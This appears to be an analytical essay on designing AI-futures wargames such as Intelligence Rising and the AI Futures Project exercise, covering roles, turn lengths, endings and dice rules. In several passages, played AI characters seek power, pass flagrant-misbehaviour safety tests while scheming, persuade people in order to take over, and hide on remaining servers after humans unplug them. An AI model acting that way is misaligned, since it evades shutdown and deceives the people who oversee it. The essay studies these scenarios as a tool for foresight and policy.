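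An AI with mixed goals can be a more instructive opponent than a villain. In the later game, the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits, and it also aimed to follow its written specification. The players used OpenAI's published rules for its models as that specification. The American labs missed the problem because their safety tests checked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The specification also required the AI to follow the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, so when a power struggle broke out inside a lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. That struggle could not have arisen if a dice roll had decided whether the AI was "safe" or "unsafe".

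The AI's player also has to play a character smarter than any human. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than those of a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. This would make the AI in these games too weak, but the facilitator may make it too strong by letting a mediocre plan succeed because the character is supposed to be brilliant. One participant in the later game noticed that its AI took over largely by persuading people, and wasn't sure that real systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercises.

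In another game, the outcome depended on this kind of allowance. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI openly went rogue, and the humans took months to unplug all the servers. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The group largely agreed that it would probably find a "sneaky way" to expand its power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people. They may well have been right, but nobody had to spell out the plan that defeated the humans. A facilitator could require the AI's player to name each step and let the others object. This would make the result easier to examine, but it would limit the AI to plans that a human player could devise.

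Designers can make the AI's side more capable by changing who plays it. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests giving the role to an online audience, since a crowd can pursue many schemes at once. But crowds are bad at keeping secrets, and many people with ordinary ideas can't match a superintelligence. A language model could play the AI instead, but models have weaknesses as players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), about an Arctic defence game that year, found that an AI system playing a hostile state behaved so rationally that it could underrepresent the psychology of the state's leaders.

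Players also need to know what the AI is. In *The Endgame*, some couldn't tell whether the three-person AI team was playing a superintelligence with its own aims or people misusing powerful models. A sentence on the role card would clear this up, but it would also rule out a crisis in which governments can't tell the two apart, like the one in the first half of RAND's exercise.

### One cautious government, two opposite endings

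The AI Futures Project's exercise has also been used to test how much depends on a single government's character. In 2026 the group published Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation and stresses that it isn't a prediction. One player took part in two related games. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the American leadership was far more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be, and led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership had those qualities and also considered American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players behaved roughly as they expected their real counterparts would.

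The humans easily won the first game, and the AIs easily won the second. The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can carry on, probably win the race and accept some risk of an AI takeover. China has less computing power and would probably lose the race, so it will accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes a pause, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading lab that don't care about the risk. In the second game, China couldn't even get trading partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

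Two runs are too few to show that a pause depends on Washington. The United States was cautious only in the first game, and China only in the second. The AI's goals were also drawn at random, and different players might have made very different deals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively, though the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

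A proper comparison would use four versions, with a cautious government in Washington, Beijing, both or neither, and the same goals for the AI each time. Running each version five times would take 20 sessions. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, so 20 sessions with 11 players each would need 220 people and 880 hours of their time. The group had run its exercise just over 30 times when it wrote that page.

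The player's explanation is more useful than the results, because people can check it without playing again. They can ask whether the United States would do better without a deal than China would, and whether Brazil would be so timid. Most role cards describe a president's powers and interests but leave his temperament to the player, and in these two games temperament may have decided the ending. Specifying it makes runs easier to compare, but takes away one of the decisions the players came to make.

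### How many AIs to put on the board

"Optimal China" also started an argument about whether one player can represent all the world's AIs. A critic expected future systems to get their goals mostly from their prompts and surrounding software, with a company's training mainly setting limits. In that case, a single model running under thousands or millions of different instructions would amount to that many AIs, equally clever but with separate goals. A game with only one to four AIs would leave out most of the conflicts.

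Someone who knew the game well replied that the number of AIs matters less than the computing power behind each. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same prompt. They made up 20 percent of the world's AIs at the start and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90 percent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so it was reasonable to model a handful of factions and treat the rest as minor troublemakers. The game also included a phase in which the public could use the most advanced AIs. Those AIs didn't change the outcome much, though the person conceded that they might have if there had been a pause.

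The reply is convincing about resources but less so about unity. AIs with different prompts came into conflict during the game, and the fight over who would write one lab's prompt shows that a faction with half the world's AIs can suddenly change its aims. Computing power can also be a poor measure of how dangerous an AI is, since the AI that beat the humans in Washington was hiding on a few machines. A reasonable compromise is to give two or three people AIs that share a model but have different instructions, and let the facilitator handle the rest. But each additional person playing an AI leaves one fewer to play a human actor and gives the facilitator another set of secret moves to resolve.

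### Who comes to play

The players matter as much as the roles, and Intelligence Rising has the best records of who they were. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38 games. University courses, training programmes and student groups arranged half of these, think tanks and other non-profits seven, AI companies four and insurers two. Government departments aren't among the named categories, although half the teams in the game are governments. Of the 35 games that weren't fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore.

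These players knew a lot about AI. In at least 39 of the games, some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this makes the players' actions more realistic. But in almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, and the facilitators acknowledge that the players' own views may be the reason. An organiser could recruit people with no interest in AI, but would then have to spend part of a four-hour session explaining it.

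People can know a lot about AI without knowing how the Chinese leadership thinks. The facilitators found that their mostly Western players were much more comfortable in Western roles, and they weren't sure that even confident portrayals were accurate. Players generally played China as steady and predictable, at least as serious about safety as the United States, and more responsible than the companies. The teams playing the Chinese government and China's technology firm often spent most of the game planning together at one table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams.

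People tend to know about the quarrels inside their own government but not those inside a foreign one, so a Western player may give Washington its elections and lobbyists but play Beijing as calm and unified. This portrayal may be accurate, but the facilitators' growing acceptance of a Chinese victory in the race rests partly on it. A China specialist at the table could object when a move seems wrong, but good specialists are scarce, and players may defer to one on matters that other specialists dispute. A written briefing is cheaper, but it only replaces the players' assumptions with the designer's.

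When an election in Intelligence Rising changes the party in the White House, the same players have to play the new president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that even American citizens didn't do this well at short notice, which weakens one of their own findings. They report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupts trust and agreements and tends to end badly for the world. They also say that the size of the disruption typically depends on how players portray the new president, and they take this as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do. It could equally be a sign of bad acting, since a player who has spent two hours building a treaty as a Democrat may think the obvious way to play a Republican is to tear it up.

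A designer could seat two people from the start, one for each party, and have them swap roles when the other party wins the election. The one out of office could play the opposition in Congress, which Intelligence Rising otherwise represents with an occasional dice check. This requires an extra player, preferably one who sympathises with the party they represent, and such people may be hard to find at an AI safety conference.

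Officials should find it easier than students to play officials, because they know which department has the legal authority to shut down a network, how long an order takes to reach the people who carry it out, and who will try to stop it. RAND deliberately recruits them. Smith and colleagues invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries. But only 17 of the 50 participants in the four cyberattack exercises were current or former officials. They made up all 11 players in the fourth exercise, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. Comparing the recommendations from those two exercises would be an easy first test of what officials add, although RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs.

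RAND asks only for what it calls light roleplay, in which players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate anyone who has held the post. So a former deputy secretary can say what she thinks the country should do, which helps someone writing a contingency plan more than someone trying to predict what a particular president would do.

Officials also know less about the roles at AI labs. Avin and colleagues found that most players had some idea of what an American president can do, but not of what the head of an AI lab can do. The AI Futures Project has had researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at its exercises, as well as congressional staff. Few organisers can attract both groups, and senior people rarely have four hours to spare. It is easier to put one experienced person on each team and fill the other seats with students, but the students will probably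 let that person make most of the decisions.

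## Choosing the start date, turn length and ending

In Intelligence Rising, the person playing the American president gets through two years in about half an hour. *Time compression* is the ratio between simulated time and the time players have to think and act, and it largely determines which events last long enough for players to respond to. The designer also chooses when the story starts and what ends it. Any of these choices can produce a result that players think came from their own decisions.

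### How long players get for each month

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report almost 200 hours of play over 43 games of Intelligence Rising, or about 4.6 hours a game. Axios also gives four to five hours. According to CSER, games often span ten to fourteen years, so a typical one might have six two-year turns. Playing those twelve years in 4.6 hours would leave about 1.9 minutes for each simulated month.

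The real figure is lower, because some of those hours probably go on introductions and debriefing. According to slides for players, titled *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a round takes about 30 minutes and a game has four to six rounds, which leaves about 1.25 minutes for each simulated month. Each team gets only two policy actions a turn, at least one of them public, so a government can take at most twelve policy actions in a six-turn game covering twelve years, with no more than six of them secret.

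The AI Futures Project's exercise is much slower. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes 30-minute rounds that each represent a few months. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance puts each round at one to three months, or 10 to 30 minutes of play per simulated month. Its session lasts three to four hours, enough for six to eight rounds at most, so the story covers between six months and two years.

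RAND's cyberattack exercise takes two hours and has two turns, set a week apart in the scenario. Each turn is a committee meeting of about an hour, played in close to real time, and the players skip the days in between.

Two smaller games compress time heavily. *AGI development role playing game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a game of five rounds, each representing three years. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, wrote a simulation for a retreat in which a round represents about six months. It allows 30 seconds for the briefing and two minutes each for open discussion, team discussion and submitting a decision.

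| Game | Playing time per turn | Simulated time per turn | Playing time per simulated month | Time covered by the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI development role playing game* | 30–40 minutes | 3 years | 0.8–1.1 minutes | 15 years |
| Contrary Research's simulation | 6.5 minutes | About 6 months | 1.1 minutes | 3 years |
| Intelligence Rising, with six turns | About 30 minutes | 2 years | 1.25 minutes (1.9 if the whole session counts) | 12 years |
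| AI Futures Project's exercise, as run in Montréal | About 30 minutes | 1–3 months | 10–30 minutes | 6 months to 2 years |
| RAND's cyberattack exercise | About an hour | One meeting, with a week between the two | About 520 minutes, averaged over the week | 1 week |

More playing time per simulated month doesn't guarantee a better game. One person played an AI Futures wargame that lasted more than six hours and another AI game that lasted an hour and a half, and thought they had learned about as much from each. In both, the facilitator had to rule quickly on players' more creative plans, and the player wished they could trust those rulings more. Slower turns help only if the facilitator also gets some of the extra time to make rulings.

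### What two-year turns leave out

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. At 1.25 minutes a month, it would take 32 seconds.

Governments in a crisis usually act in small steps. They put forces on alert, wait to see what the other side does, and then back down or go further. Teams in Intelligence Rising can't do this, because they can't reply to one another's actions until the next turn, two years later. The facilitator can improvise an exchange, but it will be brief. In one online game that the players later wrote up, American and Chinese ships sank each other near Taiwan. The clash ended when China's player said China would step back. AI negotiations were suspended for the rest of that round, and nobody had to work out how two nuclear powers backed down after losing ships.

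Later in the same game, the American team gave Alphabet permission to break an international agreement and research cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and started working on AGI. By the time the American player realised this, the United States had used both its actions for the turn. The player had about two minutes to ask the facilitator for an exception, but spent them in despair. The player later wrote that humanity's survival might depend on two such minutes.

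Two minutes at that rate represent about seven weeks, in which a real president could call in Alphabet's chief executive, go to court or send federal agents to the data centres. The player was right to take seriously that people make terrible mistakes under pressure, but the panic in the game came mostly from the clock. Someone writing the game up as a scenario would have to replace the panic with a reason for the government to do nothing for seven weeks.

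Legislation also loses detail. The write-up of that game has only one sentence on Congress's failure to pass a bill to join a Chinese-led coalition. Committee hearings, lobbying and amendments are left out, as is the year an agency might take to turn a law into rules. Players therefore see whether a policy passes but not how it gets weakened.

The limit of two actions is easier to defend. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that it introduces an "attention economy", in which a president who uses an action on AI safety can't use it on something else. Real leaders face the same trade-off. But teams assign their AI researchers separately, without using a policy action, so AI research continues every turn, while regulation takes an action that the government could have used for something else. This difference may be realistic, but the designers built it into the rules before play began.

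### What short turns leave out

A game with short turns can easily miss an election. The Montréal session opens in January 2028, a presidential election year in the United States. With three-month turns, the election comes in the fourth turn and the winner takes office in the fifth. With one-month turns, the eight turns that fit into four hours end in August, before the election. Turn length therefore determines whether voters can remove the president during the game, even if the facilitator chose it only for pacing.

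Technology also spreads slowly through an economy, because companies have to buy AI systems, reorganise around them and decide which staff they no longer need. Avin and colleagues describe the final state of one early role-play, set in 2035, in which unemployment had reached 17.1 percent and people were mostly content because of a universal basic income. A game that covers six months can hardly produce that world, because a government wouldn't have time to set up the payments. Its players may conclude that jobs matter much less than the race between AI labs, even though they have only seen the first six months.

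Institutions take even longer to set up. A safety inspectorate needs a law, a budget and people who know how to inspect an AI lab. Nobody can create one in the week between RAND's two meetings, so the committee has to rely on existing institutions. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted better ways to analyse AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. Those requests are sensible, but a group that faces a disaster with no time to build anything is very likely to wish for earlier preparation.

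RAND partly corrects for this in some sessions by asking players to *backcast*, which means working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it. In two of the cyberattack exercises, a few minutes of backcasting led players to discuss shutdown switches in networked products. They raised concerns about security, civil rights and whether so many companies would cooperate, which were some of the political questions that the one-week time frame had excluded.

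### Fixed turns and accelerating progress

If AI helps develop better AI, progress may speed up during the game, and turns of equal length would then cover very different amounts of progress.

If the rate of progress doubles every simulated year and the first two-year turn contains 3 units of progress, the second contains 12 and the third 48. In the third turn, players have the same half hour and two actions to deal with sixteen times as much change as in the first. To keep progress per turn constant, the facilitator would have to follow a two-year first turn with turns of about ten, six and four and a half months.

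Turns of variable length solve this problem, and the AI Futures Project's range of one to three months allows some variation. Another solution is to skip time between turns. One wargame about military uses of AI has three turns of six to twelve months each, and after each turn the organisers jump ahead several years to bring in new AI capabilities and hardware. Players get time for the politics of each period, but the designer alone decides how the technology develops in the skipped years.

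When each turn covers less time than the last, Congress, the courts and the wider economy have too little time to act, so AI labs and presidents dominate the last hour of play. This may be realistic if AI progress accelerates, but otherwise the designer has excluded slow institutions from the part of the story where they might have mattered most. Shrinking turns also give the facilitator power, because ending a turn in March instead of May can save a company from an investigation due in April. Announcing the length of each turn before players choose their actions helps limit this power.

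Turn length also interacts with how fast the designers make AI advance. Avin and colleagues list their sped-up timeline among the game's limitations. They explain that they couldn't run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100, that rapid change makes the game more dramatic, and that decision makers will need preparation if such changes come within decades. They mention this bias towards fast progress in every debriefing. A fast timeline is a reasonable choice for a workshop, but the date on which transformative AI arrives in a played scenario then depends on the designers' schedule as well as the players' decisions.

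### Where the story opens

The Montréal session, announced in 2026, uses a scenario that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts in a growing range of other work.

Starting late lets players spend the whole session on the period when AI changes fastest. A game that opened in July 2026 would need six three-month turns, or three hours, just to reach January 2028. But players who start late can't influence who leads the race, how many chips China has or which AI laws exist, because the briefing settles all of that.

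This particularly affects countries that are behind. China had a weak bargaining position in the "Optimal China" game partly because the game opened only nine months before superintelligence. Countries build bargaining power by constructing chip factories, training engineers and winning allies, all of which usually take years. With so little time left, the computing power each side already has matters most. In the same game, Taiwan became more important when missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, because a month of its chip production was then larger relative to the computing power that remained.

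A late start may also make treaties look harder to reach than they are. Avin and colleagues found that agreements on AI safety were easier to establish when cooperation began early in a game and grew from there. A game that opens nine months before superintelligence leaves no time for this, so players have to negotiate without any earlier cooperation while each side is close to a decisive lead. Organisers who want to know whether a pause is possible could run the same exercise from two start dates, nine months and three years before superintelligence. If treaties held only in the longer version, that would be a reason to start negotiating soon.

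The start date also affects which roles are worth playing. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* concludes that in a game starting in early 2027, an independent superintelligence probably wouldn't be running yet. The people playing the AI might have to watch at first and gain abilities as the companies released better models. This is more believable than an all-powerful AI in the first turn, but it may leave three players with nothing to do for an hour.

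For its near-future crises, RAND tells participants to assume that technology and world politics have barely changed. This avoids a long briefing and lets officials use what they know about their own departments. But the assumption fits awkwardly with the plot, in which the rogue agents are far more capable than anything the players have experienced, while defences have barely improved. Smith and colleagues began their runs in spring 2025 and set the first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, sooner than RAND's usual 12 to 18 months ahead. Setting the date relative to the day of play keeps the opening from becoming outdated. A game set in January 2028 will need a new opening once that month has passed, and anyone comparing the old runs with the new ones will have to allow for the change.

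### Ways to win, lose or stop

The early free-form role-plays usually continued until radically transformative AI emerged. CSER says the designers added victory conditions later, partly to keep the game focused on its main aims. In the version described in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team can win by leading the next highest team by three points in military, diplomatic, cyber or financial strength for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing a transformative technology, either AGI or a broad set of specialised AI services that together can do as much. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone develops a transformative technology without adequate safety measures.

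Under these rules, teams can agree to stop the race, but no team would win if twelve peaceful years passed without transformative AI.

In the game where Alphabet went for AGI, the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent had agreed to stop most research on more powerful AI. China then came close to winning through its lead in cyber power. The American team wanted a technology that would block the win and keep the game going, so it let Alphabet break the agreement. When Alphabet openly pursued AGI, China attacked it with conventional forces and cyber weapons. The United States responded with nuclear weapons, but China still ended up dominating the world.

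A scoring rule helped to break this treaty, although the scenario reads like a warning about how fragile AI treaties are. The American player later observed that one party could win or everybody could lose, but no outcome let everyone win, and asked for a version with a shared victory. Misunderstanding also contributed, because Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but hadn't understood how secret actions worked.

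Victory conditions give players a reason to compete and prevent a timid game in which everyone signs whatever treaty is on the table. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers both having no victory conditions and giving each faction specific ones, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its own. The designer felt that having none was "more 'scientific'" but still wanted some way to win, because the game would otherwise be unsatisfying to play.

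If organisers usually keep playing until transformative AI emerges, its emergence can't count as a finding. Stopping there also means the group skips some of the hardest questions, such as whether the winner shares the technology and what the losers do next. In the game above, China's player used safe AI to establish permanent Chinese-led communist rule. The write-up covers this in a sentence and says that the group did not explore the ruined United States in much detail.

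Open-ended games stop when time runs out and can finish with the main question unanswered. In the early role-play that ended in 2035, several sources had confirmed that someone had built AGI, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent. Some players may find this frustrating, but a government could plausibly be in the same position, and the debriefing can start by asking each player what they would do the next morning.

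### Why cooperation breaks down before a known last turn

People behave differently when they know a game is about to end. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why most clearly, and RAND's newsletter *The Race to AGI* (2025) applies it to competition over AGI.

Suppose two AI companies have agreed to pause, and each secretly decides every turn whether to keep the agreement. If both keep it, each scores 3 points. If only one breaks it, that company scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both break it, each scores 1. In a single turn, a company does better by breaking the agreement whatever its rival does, because it scores 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the agreement and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it.

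Fear of retaliation can't sustain the agreement if both companies know the game ends after turn six. Neither can be punished for cheating in turn six, so both cheat then. Both can foresee this in turn five, and keeping the agreement then won't prevent cheating in turn six, so they cheat in turn five as well. The same reasoning applies to turn four, and so on back to the start. Each company ends with 6 points, although both could have had 18.

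Real players seldom follow this reasoning all the way back. In laboratory experiments, people tend to cooperate for a while and then cheat near the end, and the same pattern is worth watching for in an AI-futures game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report endgames with last-minute attacks, hastily agreed treaties, and several teams reaching radically transformative AI on the final turn. An attack carries little risk when the game will be over before anyone can retaliate. Players also have no reason to save resources, because the final turn is their last chance to use them. The treaties may also result from the game ending, since a player who signs on the last turn never has to keep to the terms. If so, a scenario that ends with the signing of a treaty will seem more hopeful than it should.

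The same behaviour could also be realistic. If a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage, a real government might see this as its last chance to attack. Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion, so a late treaty may be sincere. Because radically transformative AI often arrives at the end of the session, it is hard to tell whether players are reacting to the AI or to the session ending. Facilitators could look at games that reached their scheduled last turn with nobody close to that level of AI. If attacks still increased on that turn, the session ending would be the more likely cause.

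### What designers can do about the last turn

Rolling a die after every turn and stopping on a one makes the end unpredictable. Such a game lasts six turns on average, like the fixed one, but players always have a five-in-six chance of meeting again. Suppose each company keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and never cooperates after that. Keeping the agreement then earns an average of 3 × 6 = 18 points. Cheating earns 5 points immediately and 1 in each later turn, for an average total of 5 + 5 = 10. Cooperation is therefore a reasonable choice, though it isn't guaranteed.

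The practical difficulty is that one session in six would end after the first turn, and about a third would run beyond the sixth, when participants may need to leave. A compromise is to play four turns, then toss a coin after the fourth and each later turn to decide whether to continue. With these payoffs, an even chance of continuing is just enough to make keeping the agreement as good as breaking it, and only one session in eight goes beyond six turns. Telling players that there will be four to six rounds, as in the Intelligence Rising slides, works less well in theory because everyone knows that a sixth round must be the last, so the backward reasoning can still begin there.

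Without victory conditions, China would not have been one turn from winning, and the American team would have had less reason to let Alphabet break the agreement. But an American president who won't face the consequences can still launch a reckless attack on the final turn. Contrary Research gives each team a secret condition for winning and reveals them all at the end. This makes it harder to sabotage a team just before it wins, but it may make everyone more suspicious of generous offers. The shared victory that the American player wanted would encourage treaties, perhaps so strongly that their success in the game would be weak evidence of how real governments would behave.

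For a game meant to produce scenarios, the best remedy is probably to keep playing after transformative AI arrives. A team that attacks its rival has to govern afterwards, and a team that signs a treaty has to let the inspectors in. Even one extra turn would be enough, provided players don't know it is the last. But an extra turn adds half an hour, and the facilitator has to invent much of a world that nobody understands.

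If there isn't time, the facilitator can ask each team to write down its plans for the following year before a dice roll decides whether the new AI is safe. Each team then has to work out how it would share the technology or, if it plans to keep it, explain how it expects the others to respond.

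## Writing the rules for actions, resources and technology

In the early role-plays that led to Intelligence Rising, a player could announce any breakthrough, and the facilitator decided whether it worked. Avin and colleagues replaced part of this freedom with rules for how AI research works, which advances depend on which, and how much power each team has. Whether a team develops a better language model, for example, depends on dice. The rules leave diplomacy, law and war open, so a treaty can contain anything the players can put into words.

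### One turn, step by step

Each team has four scores: *hard power* for military force, *soft power* for influence, *cyber power* for hacking and defending against hackers, and a *budget*. It also has a stock of *AI talent*, which in this game covers researchers, data and computing power.

A turn starts with discussion. In the first round, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, teams have ten minutes to get into character, go to their headquarters and agree on a plan. They can also bargain with other teams.

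Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be anything it can describe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give three examples from play: the American government offering more visas to AI researchers, Tencent recruiting through its video games, and the Chinese government bribing Chinese nationals at Western companies for research secrets. A team backs an action with its scores. For example, in the online game where Alphabet later broke a treaty, China's player put four points of soft power behind a demand that Alphabet and the United States share their AI research.

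The team separately assigns all its talent to research on new basic technologies or to developing products and capabilities from technologies it already has. It can keep this research and one of its two policy actions secret.

Finally, the facilitator resolves everyone's choices together, dealing with the secret ones in private. For each action the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. The facilitator then describes the new state of the world, and the next turn begins.

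### The technology tree and one research attempt

A *technology tree* is a fixed diagram of the advances that teams can research and the order in which they must research them. In the first structured version, technologies ran from left to right, and each unlocked a set of product and capability cards. On the sample cards for players, a technology called General Language Model adds one unit of talent. A product at the same level, Prompt Continuation, adds one point of budget, and a capability called Automated Propaganda adds one point of soft power.

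As the technology tree opened up, its many branches overwhelmed some players. They chose research at random, settled quickly for something good enough, or aimed for one distant technology. Avin and colleagues say this was partly a result of the rules, but think real developers may face a similar problem. The online version reduced the tree to two lanes with four levels. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Basic research at the fourth level leads to radically transformative AI, either as AGI, which here means a system that pursues goals of its own, or as a broad set of specialised AI services.

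In the version Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project. The published rules don't give the number of successes a technology needs, so the table shows the chances of reaching two illustrative thresholds.

| Talent on the project | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
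| 6 | 91% | 65% |
| 8 | 96% | 80% |

Suppose Alphabet has five units of talent and wants to move two of them from a more powerful model to safety research. If each project needs one success, Alphabet's chance of getting the model falls from 87 to 70 percent, and it gains a 56 percent chance of a safety advance. If each project needs two successes, its chance of getting the model falls from 54 to 26 percent, and it gains only an 11 percent chance of a safety advance. A sensible player would probably split the talent under the first rule but not under the second. A company in the game can therefore look careless about safety because of the number of successes required, which the designers chose for other reasons.

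### Concerns, global stability and the Policy Tree

New technologies also bring *concerns*, harmful side effects that the designers wrote in advance and that players can try to deal with. Concerns that nobody deals with lower *global stability*, as do hostile acts between the United States and China. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and typically drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. At that rate it would reach zero in about the sixth turn, and everyone would lose.

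Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't describe the branches of the 2023 Policy Tree, and they excluded the games that used it from their analysis. Their findings therefore come from games in which companies had a diagram of possible research but governments had no diagram of possible policies.

### The safety roll

A team that completes radically transformative AI has to roll again to find out whether its system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds. The facilitators handle this roll slightly differently, and they haven't published a threshold. In the online game, China's team spent years checking its system before deploying it, and the facilitator then rolled a ten-sided die.

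Suppose a team with no safety research needs an 8 or higher on that die to avoid disaster, a 30 percent chance. If each of three safety technologies lowers the target by two, the chance rises to 50, 70 and then 90 percent. Skipping the last technology saves some talent but triples the risk of disaster, from 10 to 30 percent.

Each team that deploys such a system makes its own roll, and the story ends badly if any of them fails. If each team has a 70 percent chance of success, two teams have a 49 percent chance of both succeeding, and three have a 34 percent chance of all succeeding. These figures hold only if the systems fail independently. If the teams had all used the same safety methods, their systems would tend to work or fail together, and a single 70 percent roll for everyone might be more accurate.

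Two-year turns help explain why several teams often reach radically transformative AI together on the last turn. A company that finishes in January and a rival that finishes twenty months later both finish in the same turn. In reality, the first company would have had those twenty months to use its lead.

Even when the teams agree and have all waited until they are highly confident that the system is safe, the facilitators typically still roll a die to decide how the story ends. They write that leaving humanity's survival to dice is something "we should all find unacceptable", but they use the die to represent how hard both safety research and global governance are. Without it, the facilitator would have to declare the system safe or unsafe, which would hide the uncertainty.

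### Twelve recurring patterns and the rules behind them

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted the patterns they kept seeing into twelve clusters and named the rules or scores connected with most of them. The last column of this table gives the most likely main source of each pattern, judging by the published rules.

| Recurring pattern | Linked rule or score | Likeliest main source |
|---|---|---|
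| Espionage and cyberwarfare | Cyber power, secret actions, hacking tools on the tree | Players, with strong encouragement from the rules |
| Several teams reach radically transformative AI together | Research progress, separate safety rolls, victory conditions | Rules |
| Technology companies race | AI talent, research progress, safety roll | Rules and players |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Victory conditions, power scores | Players, though the scoring rewards it |
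| Blocs form along national lines | The four teams | The choice of roles |
| Taiwan comes up but doesn't decide the game | Hard power, computing power | Players and the facilitator |
| Cooperation is hard and usually comes from the top down | Optional check for treaty-breaking | Players and the facilitator |
| Governments react slowly and stability falls | Concerns, shape of the tree, global stability | Rules |
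| Elections disrupt American strategy | Election dice | Rules for the timing, players for the effects |
| Tension over autonomous weapons | A capability on the tree | Players |
| Teams accumulate resources | AI talent | Rules |
| Supply disruptions slow AI but don't stop it | Policy actions that reduce talent | Rules and the facilitator |

Slow government is the result that depends most on the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns for states to deal with, unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. Their finding that companies outpace governments in most games therefore largely reflects that design. If two companies each complete two technologies in a turn, and each technology brings one concern, the two governments need all four of their policy actions just to keep up.

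The players' choices had some effect, because governments were free to act early and mostly didn't. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued radically transformative AI. The facilitators attribute this partly to a lack of inventiveness. But company players could pick their research from a diagram, while government players had to invent their own policies in half an hour. If governments act sooner when they have the Policy Tree, a diagram of policies, then the lack of one was part of the reason they were slow to act.

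The facilitators saw a **race between companies** develop almost every time all research was public. This is partly a result of the rules, which make every team use all its talent each turn, so no company can simply stop work. A company that gains a unit of talent from General Language Model rolls six dice instead of five, which raises its chance at the next technology from 54 to 65 percent if that technology takes two successes. The designers made talent important because they had observed in 2019 that DeepMind's breakthroughs were attracting researchers who then made more breakthroughs. They acknowledge that the rise of competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic has since weakened the idea that one lab takes everything.

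However, the rules let a company put all its talent into safety, so it doesn't have to race. In the online game, the American players expected the treaty against research on more powerful AI to stop that research everywhere, but the facilitator explained that companies without a player, such as OpenAI and Sony, would continue. Alphabet's player worried that one of them would build transformative AI first, and decided that if anyone was going to build it, Alphabet should. The facilitator's background companies therefore helped restart the race that the players had stopped between themselves.

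Espionage appeared in the games before the rules encouraged it. Avin and colleagues list spying, secret research and the poaching of researchers among the topics of the early role-plays, which had no cyber score or technology tree. The structured game probably made spying more common, since a player with a large enough lead in cyber power wins outright and the technology tree includes automated hacking tools. Theft of AI models or research secrets became one of the most common events in the games.

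The facilitators also observed that building up hard power can be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams have to build hard power in public. Real governments do hide weapons programmes, and the difference might disappear if a designer let teams do the same.

Deception is easy when the rules give each team a public action and a secret one. Most teams behaved well in public and used underhanded tactics in private. But players also deceived each other when no rule provided for it. In the online game, China's player copied out a revised treaty and left out China's promise not to hack anyone. The American player was in a hurry and signed it without noticing.

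In some games, the facilitator privately asks each party to a treaty whether it will comply or try to cheat, and tells it how easy cheating would be given the effort that went into verification. Usually at least one party cheats, but this can happen even when each party is likely to comply. If each of four parties complied 80 percent of the time, at least one would cheat in 59 percent of games. Asking the question also suggests cheating to players who might not have thought of it.

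**National blocs** appear in the scenarios mainly because of the choice of teams, but what happens inside them also depends on how the facilitator treats nationalisation. When the American team tries to take over an AI company, the facilitator may require one roll to overcome opposition in Congress and another to overcome the company's legal challenge. If the team had a 50% chance on each roll, three out of four attempts would fail. The facilitators treat complete nationalisation as acceptable in China but not in the West. They observe that China generally does better at developing safe AI internally, largely because its companies are easier to nationalise. This difference between the countries may be realistic, but the games assume it, so evidence for it has to come from American and Chinese law and politics.

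No rule requires the runner-up to attack, but in quite a few games the bloc that was behind chose to attack the leader to stop it from achieving radically transformative AI. The facilitators think that a state without a treaty protecting its independence may see a rival's deployment of such AI as a threat to its existence. The scoring provides a simpler motive, because a team about to lose has little to protect.

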